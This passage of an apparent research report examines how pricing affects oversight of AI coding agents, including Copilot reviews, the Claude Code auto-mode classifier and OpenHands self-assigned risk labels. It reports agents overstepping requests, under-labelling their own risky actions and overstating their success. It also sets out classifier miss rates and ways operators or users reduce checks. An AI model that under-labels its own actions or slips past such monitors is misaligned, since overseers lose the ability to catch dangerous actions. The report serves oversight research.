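The comparison is limited because the attackers wanted to disrupt the network, while an operator usually wants to complete its work cheaply. Ethereum's prices were also harder to correct. Changing them required computers across the network to update their software, and the Foundation worried that higher prices could break existing programs. A retailer can move an action to a higher tier in an afternoon, but work may pile up if it doesn't have enough reviewers.

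### Paying for code review

Copilot also sells code review, in which a tool reads proposed changes to a program and comments on possible mistakes. Users can choose among several levels of effort, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Copilot-Reviews* that Balanced and Max reviews use more credits than Lite ones. The level describes how thorough the review is, not how risky the code is. This is still closer to metered oversight than the other billing systems here, because a more thorough check costs more and someone decides whether it is worth the price.

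Until recently that cost fell on individual developers. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), each review by default came out of the developer's own Copilot allowance, and the review failed if the allowance had run out. A developer who asked for a thorough review so had less left for writing code. Reviews used up the allowance especially quickly for subscribers who had kept request billing on an annual plan. From June 2026 each of their reviews used 13 premium requests, so an allowance of 300 covered at most 23 reviews.

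GitHub has since made thorough checking the easier choice. On 28 September 2026 it raised the default effort level from Lite to Balanced, though organisations that had already selected Lite could keep it (GitHub, 2026). Since 8 October, organisations have been able to pay for their members' reviews. From 30 December this will be the default for organisations that have not made a choice, and Cornelißen reports that GitHub has warned them their spending may rise. When the organisation pays, developers no longer have a reason to save on reviews, but the organisation can still limit the budget or the effort level.

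This change could provide some of the missing evidence on metered oversight. Organisations that have not enabled paid credits will stay under the old system, so researchers could compare how often developers in the two groups request reviews before and after 30 December. The groups may differ in other ways, such as size. Researchers would also have to exclude projects that review every change automatically, because developers there don't choose whether to request a review.

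### Security logs at a premium price

When oversight is an optional purchase, a customer can avoid paying for it without mislabelling anything. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into customers' email accounts hosted by Microsoft. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports that the breach affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The hackers had access to some accounts for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

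The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff noticed suspicious activity, and the next day a detection rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off alarms. The rule analysed records of when a person or program had opened an email. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* explains that these records came only with the premium version of Microsoft's audit service. CIO Dive reports that the department had a more expensive licence that included them. An advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) says the records contained an unexpected application identifier, a sign that an unfamiliar program was reading the mail.

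In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, blamed a "cascade of security failures" at Microsoft (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*) and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It also criticized a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management (IT Brew, 2024). Its recommendations to the industry included stronger standards for audit logs, according to Robert Joyce, who worked on the report (Joyce Cyber, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

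After lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for logs, the company agreed in July 2023 to provide the enhanced logging for free. Free logs would not have stopped the hackers from getting in, and the State Department also needed staff who could write a useful detection rule. A single incident can't show how many other victims lacked the logs because of the price, or how many would have spotted the intrusion with them.

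The State Department's experience shows why customers may buy too little oversight. The department paid for the logs, but its warning also helped the other victims. A customer that considers only its own benefit will sometimes decline a log even when the combined benefit to everyone would justify its price. Including the log in the basic price avoids this, but every customer then pays for it. Anthropic did much the same when it stopped charging separately for Claude Code's classifier.

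Optional logs also weaken penalties for false labels, because an operator that doesn't buy the log saves money and is less likely to be caught. An insurer or regulator that relies on penalties would therefore need to require the log too.

### Why mispriced risk is harder to notice

Billing for computing has a built-in correction that billing for risk lacks, because the provider or its users soon notice when a price is too low. When Copilot users ran very long sessions billed as one request, GitHub paid for the servers, and it changed the tariff within 11 months. When Ethereum operations were underpriced, the network slowed down and users noticed within weeks. If an operator charges too little for reviewing large refunds, or puts a dangerous action in a cheap tier, nothing may go wrong for years. When something does, a customer may bear the loss rather than the operator.

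GitHub could also bill by tokens, which its servers can count, instead of requests, but there is no similar unit for the risk of an email or a deletion.

The Copilot accounts are the most direct evidence here of how people using AI agents respond to a unit charge, but they concern a different decision from classifying risk. Those users gave an agent more work per prompt, usually in a way the published rules allowed. They did not have to describe a dangerous action as safe, which some of them might have refused to do. Many also had a monthly allowance, and running out could interrupt their work, so they had more reason to economise than an employee whose company pays the bill.

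## How accurate agents' risk labels are in use

Some risk labels are wrong even when a high-risk label costs nothing, so the effect of a charge is the errors it adds. Suppose an agent under-labels 17 of every 100 high-risk actions when review is free, and 22 when each review costs $5. The charge accounts for five of the 22 errors, but someone who saw only the second figure might attribute all 22 to it. A researcher would have to check about 1,000 high-risk actions at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the usual standard of statistical significance.

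Measuring false alarms as well as misses helps distinguish the effect of a charge on high-risk labels from a loss of skill. The charge should make a labeller less cautious, so that it misses more dangerous actions but raises fewer false alarms, whereas a labeller that becomes less skilled does worse on both.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods of spotting risky steps on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which an attacker tries to mislead the agent. One method, Sentinel, missed 5% of the risky cases but flagged 90% of the harmless ones. Another, Progent, missed 47% and flagged 37%. The paper's own method missed 4% and flagged 37%. All seven ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better. The results illustrate the earlier point that an operator can lower its bill by choosing a different classifier. An operator that paid for every flag, and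 whose agents' actions were mostly harmless, would cut its bill by more than half by switching from Sentinel to Progent, but it would miss far more of the dangerous actions.

### When the agent labels its own actions

OpenHands' *Security* describes a coding agent in which the model that chooses an action also rates its risk. The software adds a required field, "security_risk", to the description of every tool that can change something. As the model writes a command, it also fills in this field. For a command that deletes a temporary folder, for example, it might enter "HIGH". The software stores the label with the action. A separate piece of code, the confirmation policy, then compares the label with a threshold and either runs the action or waits for the user. The label costs almost nothing because it requires no second call to a model.

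The default policy treats the four possible labels as follows:

| Label | Typical actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading or searching files | Runs |
| Medium | Editing a file, calling an outside service | Runs |
| High | Deleting a file, running a system command | Waits for the user |
| Unknown | Complex or ambiguous commands | Waits for the user |

Under these settings, calling a file edit "low" instead of "medium" doesn't affect whether it is checked. Only a false label that moves an action out of the high tier avoids a check. Leaving the risk unknown doesn't avoid it either, unless the operator has changed that setting.

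Operators can reduce the number of checks without any false labels. They can raise the risk level that triggers a check, or rewrite the instructions that tell the model what counts as high-risk. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), they can also change the confirmation policy during a session. An auditor who compared the labels with the operator's own definitions might find nothing wrong, so auditors need to review the definitions too.

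No one seems to have published a measurement of how accurate these self-labels are. OpenHands warns that attackers can manipulate the model and that unusual encodings can hide a dangerous command from it. It therefore offers additional checks based on fixed rules, such as a list of known destructive commands. When the rules and the model disagree, the software uses the higher label. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that if one of these checks breaks down, the software treats its answer as "high". An agent with a reason to choose low labels therefore couldn't overrule the fixed rules, but it could still under-label anything they don't cover.

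The closest substitute for an accuracy figure comes from Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They collected 328 records of simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They then tested nine models in three ways:

| Test | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk from a short general description | Over 98% |
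| Recognise the risk from the full record of the task | 60–88%, depending on the model |
| Continue the task without doing anything risky | 5–26%, depending on the model |

The second test is the closest to self-labelling. The average pass rate was 78%. If that rate held when agents labelled their own actions, they would under-label about 22 of every 100 high-risk actions even with no charge for oversight. However, the models judged finished records rather than steps they were about to take. Every record also contained a risk, so a model that always answered "risky" would have passed, and the test can't measure over-labelling. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

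The gap between the second and third tests suggests that models often take risks they could have recognised. The share of fully safe runs rose from 9% to 72% when Tang and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-4o criticise each proposed action. Telling the agent to be careful raised the share to only 54%. Requiring a risk label might also lead a model to consider risk before acting, but the experiment did not test that.

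More recent models still overlook risks. *AURA-Eval* (2026) includes scenarios in which an agent has no safe way to do what the user asked. The leading models showed no awareness of the risk in about 20% of their outputs, and 64–77% of those cases ended in an unsafe action. Vaguely noticing a risk was not enough to make the models act safely, but unsafe actions became much less common when a model went on to assess the risk explicitly. These results come from the models' own reasoning, not from a label they had to choose, and the models might have done better if asked directly about risk.

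Agents can also be too optimistic about their work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports one result in which agents using a Gemini model, after finishing, estimated a 77% chance that they had succeeded, but only 22% of the attempts had. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work usually gave better estimates. Success is different from safety, but an agent that wrongly believes its database change worked may give the next step too low a risk label.

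### Labels from tool authors

A tool's author can also be wrong about risk. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should not rely on an author's hints unless they trust the server. OpenHands uses such hints as one source of information about risk.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a tool's author can mark it as requiring user interaction. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code then asks the user before each call, even if the user has written a rule that would normally allow it. Because the mark can only increase checking, an author gains nothing by adding it falsely, and Claude Code can accept it from an untrusted server. An author can still leave the mark off a dangerous tool, in which case calls to it go through the usual checks.

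### Claude Code's separate classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action can run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version, in which the agent could read files and edit those inside the user's project without the classifier's approval, but needed it for most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier gives only two labels, allow or block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

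The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a lower label, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. The first of its two stages makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information at greater length and makes the final decision.

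Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real cases in which the agent was overeager, meaning it tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
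|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms by about 95% but more than doubled misses. Anthropic accepted more under-labelling in return for fewer interruptions, and charging for high-risk labels would encourage much the same trade-off.

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

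In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly allow the agent to overwrite the project's history. A classifier that only had to choose a risk tier might have labelled these actions correctly, so 17% may overstate the error rate for risk labels.

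Even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the classifier's blocks can be mistakes. If one in every 1,000 actions sent to it were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. More than four in five blocks would be false alarms, which would give users a reason to loosen the rules even if checking were free.

Later tests gave different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a comparison with human testers. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's project. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier missed dangerous actions far more often when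 the scope or risk of a task was deliberately unclear. The tests used different actions, so the figures don't form a trend. For the same reason, an experiment on the effect of a charge would need to use the same actions at every price.

### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and in August it reported 97%. Most requests are for routine commands, so even careful users would approve a large majority. Still, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests they read plans more closely.

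A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. Its 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester refused a command that the classifier had allowed.

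The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful in real projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either side would have stopped a harmless one.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The classifier's results did not change with the length of the session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the human figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue is also a plausible explanation, and it would make the same reviewer less reliable for an agent that sends many requests than for one that sends few.

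Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, which could explain part of the difference. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when changing live systems and checks each tool call by hand.

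Approval requests take up developers' time even when nobody charges for them. If each takes five seconds, 200 requests a day take about 17 minutes, worth roughly $8 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier. Because that time is spread over many small interruptions, it may bother a developer more than the total suggests.

Users avoid permission prompts in ways that an operator might use to avoid a fee. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, much like the standing permissions that some Codex users had given. Such a rule in effect permanently labels almost anything an agent can do as low risk. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips nearly all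 permission checks.

Auto mode partly reverses this by ignoring the broadest rules, so the commands they cover go to the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Auto mode also requires less of the user's attention. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

Some users choose more checking when a mistake would be embarrassing or expensive. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Both spent their own time preventing mistakes that would have reflected on them. Vorwerck wrote about them for Anthropic's website, so they may not be typical customers.

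If attention already affects labels this much, making human review free would not remove the incentive to under-label.

### When Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that it might slightly increase token use, cost and waiting time. The classifier's tokens counted towards the user's consumption, which made auto mode a weak form of metered oversight. Checking an action used more tokens if the classifier's first stage flagged it, because the action then needed a second, longer judgement. The increase was probably small, because the second stage reused most of the text that the first had processed. Users didn't choose the label, but they could avoid the charge by approving commands by hand, writing narrow rules that allowed them in advance, or turning off permission checks.

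On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions. Enterprise customers, pay-per-use developers and people who used Claude through another company's cloud service still paid. Anthropic said it planned to extend the change to them in the coming month.

On 19 September, Anthropic made a new version of the classifier the default for these remaining customers. It runs on the server as part of the agent's ordinary requests and adds no charge. If a customer's connection doesn't support it, Claude Code can fall back on separate classifier requests. These are still billable on those accounts, and Claude Code warns the user about the charge. Since 23 September, a prompt in two families of code editors has let users continue or stop when this happens. The share who stop could give some direct evidence of how people respond to being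 charged for checks.

The August announcement gives no reason for dropping the charge. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default for the same subscribers, who would otherwise have paid for a check they hadn't chosen.

The announcement also contains no usage data from before and after the price change, so it can't show whether the charge distorted anything. Even with such data, the effect would be hard to isolate, because the new default took effect on 14 August, a week after the charge ended, and would have increased the use of auto mode whatever the price. Data from the week in between would be more informative, because subscribers no longer paid the charge while other customers still did. If the charge had discouraged checking, subscribers should have moved towards auto mode that week more than other customers did. But the announcement also drew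 subscribers' attention to auto mode, which could have had the same effect. Users also never set the classifier's labels, so even a clear result would show only whether people were more willing to have their agents' actions checked.

Anthropic writes the classifier's rules and now bears most of the cost of these checks, so it has a reason to check less. But on 23 September, four days after making the server-side classifier the default for the remaining customers, it extended the classifier's review to shell commands that only read data or run inside a sandbox.
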